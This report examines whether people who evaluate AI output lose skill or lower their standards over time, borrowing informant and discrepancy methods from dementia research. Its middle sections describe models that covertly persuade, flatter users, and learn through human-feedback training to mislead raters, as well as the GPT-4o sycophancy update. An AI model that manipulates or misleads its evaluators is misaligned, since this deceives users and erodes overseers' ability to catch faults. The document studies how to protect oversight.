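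About three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The students who wrote essays against their own position similarly lost track of what they had thought before. The autocomplete experiments did not establish why writing changes opinions. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may have faded within days.

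The failed warnings suggest that a training session on AI bias may not protect an employer's evaluators. Sánchez mentions a similar result in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Changing the order of work might help more. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The experiments did not test that habit, but the reviewer could adopt it by noting her verdict on a piece of code before she reads the agent's description of it.

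### Covert and open persuasion

The autocomplete experiments showed people slanted text on a topic they had to write about. An AI in everyday use has fewer opportunities to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had people use it for ordinary purposes for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a natural opening came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each user in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

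Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. Converted into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point for covert argument, too little to distinguish from zero in this sample, and by 21 points for the open conversation.

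Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom took place. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economics news and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did bring it up, it devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who had more of these exchanges were no more persuaded than users who had few. The influence may also have worn off over time. Among users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was about three times the average, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data and caution against reading it as cause and effect.

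The code reviewer's situation is closer to the open conversation than these users' situation is. Everything the agent writes to her concerns the work she is judging. An agent that submits code usually explains what it did and why the result is correct. This is in effect an argument for approval, and she reads several a day. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power of AI in experiments has not shown up in the wider world. If the main obstacle is getting people to read the arguments, evaluators are an exception, because reading them is their job.

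It would still be wrong to expect a 21-point effect on her. Many Americans have no settled view on basic income and cannot run a test to see who is right, whereas she can run the code. The researchers also measured the effect only immediately after the open conversation.

Participants in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but still changed their views. Users of the covert chatbot also noticed a little, as they rated it slightly more biased than other users did and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

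*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why an AI's explanations could be hard to resist. The study compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Much of their advantage came from producing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Reviewers also see long, detailed explanations when an agent describes its own work.

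*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model, though some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had said that an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with one. For the same reason, a reviewer who would dispute a colleague's explanation might not dispute an AI agent's.

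### Judging answers that the judge cannot produce

Persuasion matters most when the evaluator knows less than the system. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, judge systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested some simple versions of these methods on people. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The paper also discusses automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct.

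Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts of a 2022 study in which people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they did not consult the model at all. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy produces good scores, but a person who follows it catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could have answered unaided, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

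In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions with two possible answers, hard enough that most participants would have been close to guessing without help. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Someone who did that would have caught none of the model's errors, so a good overall score is weak evidence of good oversight.

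Other participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that reading both sides did help on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and could check its claims online. Half also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its work, but these did not make them more accurate overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.

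For an employer, that is perhaps the most worrying result so far, because more checking is the obvious remedy for careless approval. The freelancers did check, and some became more confident in a mistake. Unlike a code reviewer, though, they had no expertise in the subjects they were checking. According to the paper, the results apply only to the simple methods it tested. It also measured bias at only one stage of people's experience with AI, so researchers would have to test the same evaluators repeatedly to find out whether such bias grows over a year of working with the same system.

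### Flattery and agreement

An AI can also influence a person's judgment through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

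At work, a sycophantic agent might agree with whatever the reviewer seems to think. If she asks, "This handles the empty case, doesn't it?", such an agent would say yes. The answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats her own. A reviewer whose standards have slipped would hear that her standards are fine. This is an extrapolation, since Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, not technical work.

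People also give higher ratings to other kinds of misleading AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it was effective at both. Participants rated it as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Later corrections reversed the model's influence, and telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

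The largest study of user approval in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They classed an exchange as potentially disempowering if it could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering exchanges more often than to conversations in general. Users who seemed to have acted on what the assistant told them tended to rate the exchange poorly, except when they had adopted a false belief.

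Only a minority of users give these ratings, and the researchers classified the conversations by their potential for harm because they could not follow what happened to the users. Even so, the pattern fits the experiments. People approve of some answers that are bad for them, and often realize this only after they experience the consequences.

### How weaker judgment could feed into training

Approval has effects beyond a single conversation because developers use it to train models. Typically, they collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. Because the reward model learns from people's ratings, it is not trained to penalise flaws that the raters failed to notice.

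The loop Mitchell and colleagues describe starts with tired or disengaged overseers, but lost skill or shifted standards could also start it. Evaluators approve output they would once have rejected, and the developer trains the next version on those approvals, so it produces more output that suits their weakened judgment. The evaluators then have even less reason to object and get less practice at finding faults, so their judgment may weaken further.

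A hypothetical example with the code reviewer shows how a change in her skill could reverse what the system learns. Suppose that, of 20 faulty pieces of code, ten have an obvious fault, such as a button that does nothing, and ten have a hidden one, such as a failure on rare inputs. Last year she rejected nine of the pieces with obvious faults and six of those with hidden faults. This year her skill is weaker, and she rejects five with obvious faults and one with a hidden fault. Suppose too that the agent can avoid the hidden fault by writing longer code, and that in both years she rejects two in ten of the longer pieces because they are tedious to read.

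Last year the reviewer rejected the longer code 20% of the time and the short faulty code 60% of the time, so the agent did better with the longer code. This year she still rejects the longer code 20% of the time, but she rejects the short faulty code only 10% of the time. Training on last year's verdicts would teach the agent to handle rare inputs, while training on this year's would teach it to ignore them. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent knowing anything about the reviewer.

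Researchers have measured some links in this loop directly. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that people approve more carelessly with exposure, at least within a session. Careless or less skilled evaluators approve more faults almost by definition. The work on sycophancy and the Claude conversations has also firmly established that approval partly rewards things other than quality.

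Direct evidence also shows that training on approval can make a model better at winning approval it does not deserve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and then asked people to judge the answers under time limits. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems. The evaluators' abilities had not declined, so ordinary human limits are enough to start the process.

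OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The update included several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

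An experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that such training might also favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. They took the opening messages of conversations from the covert group, generated replies under both sets of instructions, and scored the replies with a publicly available reward model. Covertly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Training with that reward model would therefore discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion. The researchers did not report how neutral replies scored, so the comparison does not show that training would encourage covert persuasion.

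Two steps in the argument are still inferences. The first is that evaluators' judgment gets worse over months of work with an AI system. The colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence, and they conflict. The second is that a model trained on the ratings of evaluators with long exposure to an AI system will be worse than one trained on the ratings of new evaluators. A developer could test this by having both groups rate the same outputs, training a model on each set of ratings, and giving both models the same hidden tests. The earlier finding that scientists' changing ratings could erase a system's apparent gains shows that such changes matter for training, but it does not show that the scientists' judgment got worse.

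*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports the experiments that have come closest to observing the whole loop, in which people's judgments shape an AI system and the system then shapes people's judgments. Participants judged whether the 12 faces in an array looked on average more happy or more sad. They were slightly biased towards "sad" at first, and an algorithm trained on their answers became more biased than they were. New participants then gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's and could change their minds. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time, and over many trials their judgments became more biased too. This was a simple visual task, and the algorithm learned from people's answers rather than from their approval of its output.

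Developers have ways to interrupt the loop. They also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, so human approval doesn't affect those scores. But automatic checks can miss faults too, as they missed the hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Developers can also combine ratings from many people. This works well against individual lapses, because evaluators are unlikely to all have a bad day at once, but it helps much less if they have all spent the year with the same system and stopped noticing the same faults.

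## Reports from people who know the person being assessed

If the code reviewer cannot tell whether her judgment has changed, her employer could ask someone who works with her. Doctors assessing dementia similarly compare the patient's account with that of an informant, usually a spouse or an adult child. The informant does not have the disease, but working with the agent may have changed the judgment of the reviewer's colleagues too.

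### The same questions for patient and informant

Researchers who study unawareness in Alzheimer's disease most often use the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia. It has 30 questions about how often the patient has trouble with things like remembering appointments, handling money or finding the way in a new place, and about whether the patient's mood and behaviour have changed. The patient and the informant fill in separate forms with the same questions, worded in the third person for the informant, who does not see the patient's answers. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"), so a form totals between 0 and 90. The discrepancy score is the informant's total minus the patient's, so it is positive if the informant reports more trouble than the patient does.

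Suppose a retired teacher with Alzheimer's disease and his daughter fill in the two forms, with these invented results:

| Question | Teacher | Daughter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgets appointments | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Has trouble finding his way in new places | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Forgets what he meant to buy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Has trouble with paperwork | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Has trouble feeding himself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
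| Is more irritable | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The other 24 questions together | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| Total | 12 | 42 | 30 |

Whether a difference of 30 counts as anosognosia depends on the cut-off. Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024), in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, describe an established scheme in which patients who score above 32 are unaware, those from 15 to 31 are borderline, and those at 14 or less are aware. The teacher would be borderline. But the researchers counted anyone who scored 14 or more as unaware, which would include him. Of their 60 patients, 14 met this cut-off. Their average score was only 22, so most would have been borderline under the older scheme.

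Gambina, Valbusa and colleagues (2015), in *The Italian Validation of the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia in Alzheimer's Disease*, ignored small disagreements. They took 16 of the questions, mostly about memory and everyday tasks, and counted those on which the informant's answer was at least two points higher than the patient's. They diagnosed anosognosia if there were at least four such questions. The first four rows of the table all qualify, so by this rule the teacher is unaware.

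To check the rule, Gambina and colleagues had neurologists classify 130 patients as aware or unaware based on an interview. The rule's result matched the neurologists' opinion for 42 of the 47 patients they considered unaware (a sensitivity of 89%) and 78 of the 83 they considered aware (a specificity of 94%). That is close agreement, but the neurologists' opinion is itself a judgment, since nobody can measure awareness directly.

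Healthy people and their informants do not agree exactly either. Eslami-Amirabadi, Scheffler and colleagues (2026), in *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit*, used a different questionnaire with 30 questions, on which a gap of more than 20 points counts as clinically meaningful. On average, 42 healthy participants rated their own abilities about 5 points lower than their informants did, whereas 57 people with Alzheimer's disease rated theirs about 11 points higher. Eighteen of the patients, but none of the healthy participants, rated themselves more than 20 points higher than their informants did. Before using such a questionnaire with code reviewers, an employer would need to know how far reviewers' ratings of themselves usually differ from their colleagues' ratings of them. If reviewers normally rate themselves a little lower than their colleagues do, a gap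 of zero could already be a sign of a problem.

### The clinician's rating

A clinician can also interview both the patient and the informant and form an overall judgment. For the Clinical Insight Rating Scale, the clinician talks to them separately, then rates the patient's awareness of the reason for the visit, the cognitive problems, the difficulties in everyday life and the progression of the illness. Each item is scored 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight or 2 for none, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, classed patients who scored 2 or more as anosognosic.

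The teacher might say that he came because his daughter is worried about his memory (1) and that his memory is a bit worse than it was (1). He might add that he still does all the household accounts, which his daughter in fact took over last year (2), and that nothing has changed since then (2). His total would be 6.

An interview lets the clinician question the informant's account, which subtracting one questionnaire score from another does not. If a daughter says that her father "can't do anything any more", the clinician can ask what happened last week. In the 2018 study, clinicians' ratings of 27 patients correlated at 0.61 with scores on the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia. Some of that agreement arises because both methods use the same informant, and a clinician who believes a mistaken informant will repeat the mistake.

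### Whether informants know better

A discrepancy score shows that two people disagree, but not who is right. To find out, researchers record what both people say and later check whose concerns proved correct.

*Do informant-reported subjective cognitive complaints predict progression to mild cognitive impairment* (2022) pooled studies of older people who had no measurable impairment at the start. Complaints from informants and from the people themselves both predicted later impairment or dementia. The estimate was 1.38 for informants (confidence interval 1.16 to 1.64) and 1.27 for self-reports (1.06 to 1.53), where 1 would mean no connection. The intervals overlap widely, so informants may have no real advantage at this stage. *Examining the role of participant and study partner report* found a similarly small difference. People whose informants reported many problems developed dementia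 at 2.5 times the rate of others, and people who reported many problems themselves did so at twice the rate.

Some of an informant's answers are more useful than others. *Evaluating self- and informant-reported complaints as predictors of cognitive progression* (Horakova, Jester and colleagues, 2026) followed 261 people who had gone to Czech memory clinics because they felt that their mind was declining, but whose test results were normal. The participants and their informants answered the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers then tested the participants for an average of 4.2 years. The total number of complaints predicted decline about equally well from either source. But when an informant said that the person's memory had changed, that person's overall score fell by an extra 0.14 standard deviations per visit, compared with an extra 0.06 when the participants said so themselves.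 One possible reason is that 56% of the participants reported a change in their memory but only about a third of the informants did, and an answer is less informative about any one person when most people give it.

These participants had come to a clinic because they were worried, so few can have been unaware. Horakova and colleagues note that informants' advantage seems to grow as people decline. They also cite a study in which people who later developed mild impairment noticed a change before their informants did. In *Increased Worry Associated with Self-Reported, but Not Informant-Reported, Subjective Cognitive Decline*, a ten-year study, people whose concern about themselves grew had a much higher risk of dementia. Growing concern among informants did not improve the prediction.

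The employer should therefore ask the reviewer herself as well as her colleagues. In the first months, she may be the only person who knows that she approved a long submission after reading half of it. If she says she is getting careless, her employer should take that seriously, even if nobody else has noticed. A colleague's report becomes more valuable later, when she may have stopped noticing her own lapses.

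### What distorts an informant's report

Using discrepancy scores means assuming that the informant is right. Valera-Bermejo, De Marco and Venneri (2022), in *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, call the informant's answers the "standard-of-truth". To justify this, they had a senior clinician screen the caregivers for neurological and psychological problems that could make them unreliable, and they excluded patients without a reliable informant.

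Ordinary clinics cannot be so selective, and many people have no informant. In *Examining the role of participant and study partner report*, 421 of 1,097 participants (38%) had none. Some AI evaluators would also lack one. For example, a freelancer who rates a model's answers alone at home may have no colleague who has watched her work.

Informants who feel overburdened report more impairment. Simone, McKniff and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Caregiver Burden and Mood Symptoms on Informant‐Reported Functional Abilities*, studied 183 older adults, most of them cognitively healthy. Informants' sense of burden had a correlation of 0.61 with the impairment they reported. Reported impairment was less strongly correlated with the older adults' cognitive test results (0.35 in magnitude). The older adults' own cognition and mood explained 12.7% of the variation in informants' reports. Adding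 the informants' mood, anxiety and burden raised this to 36.9%.

This could mean that tired informants exaggerate. But they may also be tired because the person they look after struggles with daily life in ways that a cognitive test doesn't fully pick up. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two explanations. Gambina and colleagues also found that more burdened caregivers gave more negative ratings, and that burden was greater when the patient was more ill and needed more hours of care. *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index* reports that the gap between patients' and caregivers' ratings of apathy was moderately related to the caregiver's burden and only weakly to the patient's cognitive ability.

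A small exaggeration can change a diagnosis. The teacher's score was 30, which is borderline. If his daughter had filled in the form after a bad week and answered one point higher on three questions, he would have scored 33 and been classified as unaware, even though he had not changed.

Informants can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *The daily life of patients with dementia* compared what caregivers said with what an examiner saw when patients attempted everyday tasks. The caregivers were more pessimistic than the examiner on nine of the ten items. By contrast, studies in the United States and Europe had found that caregivers overestimated what patients could do. One possible explanation for the pessimism is that many caregivers do things for patients rather than with them, so they no longer see what the patients can manage. Something similar could happen in a software team if the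 agent writes all the code, because the reviewer's colleagues would not see whether she could still write it herself.

Researchers often require informants to have a minimum amount of contact with the person being assessed. In *Effects of Anosognosia on Static and Dynamic Amplitudes of Low-Frequency Fluctuation* (Fu, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the informant had to spend at least ten hours a week with the participant. But Cacciamani and colleagues describe a study in which informants' ratings predicted actual decline better than chance even when the informants lived apart from the patient or spoke to the patient less than once a day.

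Family conflict is harder to allow for. Eslami-Amirabadi and colleagues found that the more patients overestimated their own abilities, the more distressed their caregivers were. Their example is driving, where a caregiver often has to stop a patient who sees no reason to stop. The caregiver then has a motive to stress the patient's failures and the patient has a motive to deny them, both of which could widen the gap between their accounts. A similar dispute could arise at work if the answers affected the reviewer's pay or her job. A colleague who keeps having to repair code that she approved might exaggerate her lapses. A friend might play them down, and so might a manager whose bonus depends on how fast the team ships.

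### Who could report on an evaluator

The reviewer's immediate colleagues know her work best. An employer could have her and one of them separately fill in parallel forms of a questionnaire with concrete questions, like the one for dementia. It could ask how often she runs the code before approving it, how often she sends code back because it fails on rare inputs, and how often someone else later finds a fault in code she approved. The employer would have to keep the results out of pay decisions, or people would soon answer tactically.

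A former colleague who worked with her before she started using the agent, and has since moved to another team, could describe what she used to be like. The colleague's memory may be no more reliable than hers, so it would help to show the colleague some of her old reviews alongside recent ones. Without the recent ones, the colleague would be like a son who last saw his father five years ago and can describe him before the illness but not as he is today.

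An unexposed evaluator, who has worked with the AI system very little or not at all, has the opposite strengths. This person has not spent a year working with the agent, as the reviewer has, but probably does not know the reviewer and so cannot answer questions about her habits. They could instead go through a sample of her recent approvals and note which ones seem careless. That is closer to the clinician's rating than to a relative's report.

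Even a stranger can notice cognitive problems. *Self- and interviewer-reported cognitive problems in relation to cognitive decline and dementia* followed middle-aged and older people in China for seven years and in Europe for eight. Those in whom an interviewer had noticed cognitive problems declined faster and were more likely to develop dementia. The link with decline was strongest when participants had also reported problems themselves. But those interviewers knew how a healthy person of that age answers questions, while an outsider who talks to a code reviewer has much less idea of what to expect.

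### When the informant has changed too

Suppose that the reviewer's judgment has become more lenient by *s* points on some scale, and that she reports no change. A colleague judges her by his own present standards. If he has shifted in the same direction by a fraction *k* of her shift, he will see only the remaining part, *s* − *ks*. He may also be too harsh or too kind to her for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, which adds a bias *b*. The discrepancy that the employer can expect on average is then

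(1 − *k*)*s* + *b*

With *s* = 10, *k* = 0.6 and no bias, the discrepancy is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so only 4 points of the reviewer's 10-point shift are visible. The table adds other informants, also with invented values.

| Informant | *k* | *b* | Discrepancy if she has shifted by 10 | Discrepancy if she has not changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexposed and fair | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Colleague, fair | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
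| Colleague and friend | 0.6 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Colleague with a grudge | 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The friend's report does not show the shift at all. The colleague with a grudge reports the right figure, but only by accident. That colleague would report 6 points for a reviewer who had not changed, which is more than the fair colleague reports for one who has shifted by 10. An employer who sees only the discrepancy cannot tell these cases apart.

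In a clinic, *k* is usually close to zero, because the teacher's daughter does not have Alzheimer's disease. It can be higher if the informant is an elderly spouse with memory problems, which is a good reason to screen caregivers. Otherwise the main difficulty is *b*, the strain and conflict that clinical researchers have studied. If the evaluators all use the same system, *k* could be large, and asking more people would not reduce it. Five fair colleagues with *k* = 0.6 would still report 4 points on average.

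If *k* is unknown, the employer cannot correct for it. A discrepancy of 4 from a fair informant means a shift of 4 if *k* is zero, 10 if *k* is 0.6, and 40 if *k* is 0.9. *k* can also be greater than 1. A colleague who relies on the agent more than the reviewer does may have shifted further than she has, and would then judge her too strict.

The bias is easier to deal with, at least partly. The reviewer and her colleague could fill in the questionnaire before the team starts using the agent. She cannot yet have shifted because of the agent, so the discrepancy on that day is an estimate of *b*, and the employer can subtract it from later results. This works only while the two get on about as well as they did at the start.

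To estimate *k*, the employer needs at least one informant who has not shifted. If an unexposed evaluator reports 10 points and a colleague reports 4, and both are fair, the colleague has missed 6 of the 10 points and his *k* is 0.6. The employer could then cautiously apply this value to the colleague's reports on other reviewers, since each reviewer may have shifted by a different amount.

The wording of the questions also matters. A colleague who is asked "Does she check the code thoroughly?" is likely to apply his own idea of thoroughness, which may have slipped along with hers. His answer to "Did she run the code before approving it?" does not depend on his standards, so *k* should be near zero even if he uses the agent all day. But such questions cover only her habits, not whether she can still recognise a bad design.

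### Outside assessors at AI companies

Two AI developers recently let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study their inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

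These people assess models and safeguards. Neither arrangement has them check whether the company's own evaluators have lost skill or lowered their standards. Finding a weak safeguard does not show that anyone's judgment is impaired, because the staff may have been short of time, or may have known about the weakness and accepted it.

Their work does, however, produce something like a discrepancy score. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The two organisations broadly agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the strength of the evidence. This could mean that Anthropic's staff had come to accept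 weaker evidence than they once did. But METR may always have demanded more evidence than Anthropic, and that difference would belong to *b*. Only a series of such comparisons over several years could show whether the gap was growing.

The review also shows why access matters. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An informant who sees only what the company publishes may get too favourable an impression, like a relative who sees the person only on their best behaviour.

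Access also causes problems. An assessor who sits with a company's staff for a year hears their arguments every day and may come to find the same things normal, which raises *k*. One who hopes to keep that access has a reason to be gentle, which lowers *b*. The right to publish without a veto helps with the second problem but not the first. Companies and assessors could replace the people on site every year or so, and ask a few others to read the same evidence from outside. These assessors are also already exposed to AI models before they arrive, because they study them for a living and presumably use them in their own work.

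If a developer wanted to learn about its evaluators, it could extend the arrangement with little extra work. When an assessor and a staff member both judged whether a test result was worrying, each could write down their verdict before hearing the other's. The developer would then have a record of how often staff were less worried than assessors, and whether that was changing. The staff would have to know about the record and agree to it, since it would contain information about them as well as about a model.

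### Keeping some people unexposed

A patient's dementia does not spread to the family, but an AI system usually reaches a whole team at once. A software company that buys a coding agent will probably give it to everyone, and after a year all of the reviewer's colleagues would have been exposed to it.

Finding reviewers elsewhere is of limited help. A reviewer from another company may never have used this agent but may have used a similar one every day and picked up the same habits. The newcomers to Chatbot Arena showed that people's standards can change before their first recorded use of a system. Young programmers who learned their trade with an AI assistant may never have had the skill that the employer is worried about losing. The few experienced people who still avoid AI often do so by choice, and some of them dislike it. They would have a low *k* and perhaps a large *b*.

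The easiest remedy is to introduce a system in stages. An employer could give the agent to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers six months before the rest, and the second half could act as informants on the first in the meantime. Random selection matters because otherwise the enthusiasts would go first and the sceptics would judge them. The second half can act as informants only until they get the agent themselves, so this method can reveal only changes that happen within six months.

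For slower changes, an employer would have to keep a small group of reviewers who go on working without the agent. They would need real work to stay in practice, and they would produce less than their colleagues. They would have good reason to fear for their careers, so the employer would have to pay them properly and promise not to hold their lower output against them. Several companies could share such a group if they could agree on confidentiality. People who have recently retired or been on long leave might also fill this role, though they may be out of practice for reasons unrelated to AI.

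If the Norwegian colonoscopy trial generalizes, people may regain some skill after a period without the tool, so a former user might become a useful informant again. Nobody knows whether their standards also recover. A reviewer who is used to the agent's style could still find it normal long after she stops using the agent.

Even well-protected informants gradually become exposed to the agent, because they have to read what it wrote to comment on the reviewer's approvals. An employer can slow this by showing them the code without the agent's explanations, limiting each person to a few sessions a year, and asking them only the questions that colleagues who use the agent cannot answer.

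## Comparing what people think they can do with what they do

A colleague can only report how the code reviewer seems to him, and his judgment may have changed along with hers. A test with known answers avoids this problem. Doctors can give a patient a memory test, ask how well it went and compare the patient's estimate with the score. This also produces a discrepancy score, but it uses a test result instead of an informant's opinion. An employer could similarly plant known mistakes in the code the reviewer reads and ask her how many she expects to catch.

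### How clinicians measure the gap

Tondelli and colleagues used this method in their 2018 study of 27 patients, alongside the clinician's rating and the informant questionnaire. The patients took five tests of memory and of executive function, which includes planning and suppressing automatic responses. They rated their own performance on each test from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers used published norms to convert each test score to the same scale, then subtracted the converted score from the patient's rating. The result can range from −4, the largest possible underestimate, to +4, the largest possible overestimate, with 0 meaning the rating was accurate.

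Suppose the retired teacher has to retell a short story he heard earlier. He thinks he did well and gives himself a 3, but he left out so much that he scores 1 against the norms. His discrepancy score is +2.

The 12 patients with Alzheimer's disease overestimated themselves on all five tests, by an average of 0.16 to 1.25 points depending on the test. The other 15, who had mild cognitive impairment, underestimated themselves on four of the five. But the groups were small, and the differences between them could have been due to chance.

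The timing of the clinician's question matters. A prediction before the test shows what patients believe about their abilities when they decide, for example, whether to drive. A rating afterwards shows whether they noticed how the test went. Bertrand and colleagues reported that patients overestimated themselves less after taking a test than before it.

Subtracting patients' scores from their self-ratings can mislead. If two patients both rate themselves 2, and one scores 3 and the other 0, their discrepancies are −1 and +2. The second looks unaware, but both may have guessed the middle of the scale. The scale also prevents people with the lowest possible score from underestimating themselves and people with the highest from overestimating. In the 2018 study, patients with lower scores had larger discrepancies on every test, which is partly a result of this arithmetic. A better sign of awareness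 is whether people's ratings rise and fall with their performance.

### How far the methods agree

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that gradually impairs movement, thinking and behaviour. van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot (2025), in *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease*, looked for unawareness in 117 Dutch carriers of the gene, 84 of whom did not yet have definite movement symptoms. A physician and a neuropsychologist separately judged whether each participant lacked awareness. Each participant and a partner or close relative also completed the same questionnaire about the participant's apathy, disinhibition and executive problems. Finally, the researchers compared participants' own answers about executive problems with their scores on cognitive tests. (This was not quite a prediction, because the questionnaire asked about behaviour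 and not about the tests.)

| Method | People it identified as unaware |
| --- | --- |
| Physician's judgment | 13 |
| Neuropsychologist's judgment | 17 |
| Either clinician's judgment | 24 |
| Gap between participant and relative | 5 |
| Gap between participant and test scores | 6 |
| At least one method | 30 |

The clinicians, the relatives and the tests mostly identified different people. Their lists had 24, 5 and 6 names, or 35 in total, and included 30 different people, so at most five people were on more than one list. The physician and the neuropsychologist agreed on only six unaware people, compared with about two expected by chance. Both had to answer "no" whenever they were in doubt, so they may have disagreed mainly about borderline cases.

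The small numbers for the two gaps come partly from the cut-off. Van der Zwaan and colleagues counted people as unaware if their gap was at least 1.96 standard deviations from the group's average gap. In a bell-shaped distribution, only about 5% of people are that far from the average in either direction, so the rule would have picked out a handful however many were really unaware. If all the participants had overestimated themselves by the same amount, the average gap would have been just as large, and nobody would have been counted as unaware. An employer who compared each reviewer with the team's average would likewise miss a loss of skill shared by the whole team.

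In Alzheimer's disease the methods agree somewhat better. In the 2018 study, the informant questionnaire correlated at 0.59 with the gap between patients' self-ratings and their performance on a short test of executive function, but only at 0.20 to 0.42 with the gaps on the other four tests. Patients who overestimated themselves on one test did not reliably do so on another. Tondelli and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 92 patients by Hannesdottir and Morris, in which the clinician's rating and the informant questionnaire agreed with each other but not with the gap on tests.

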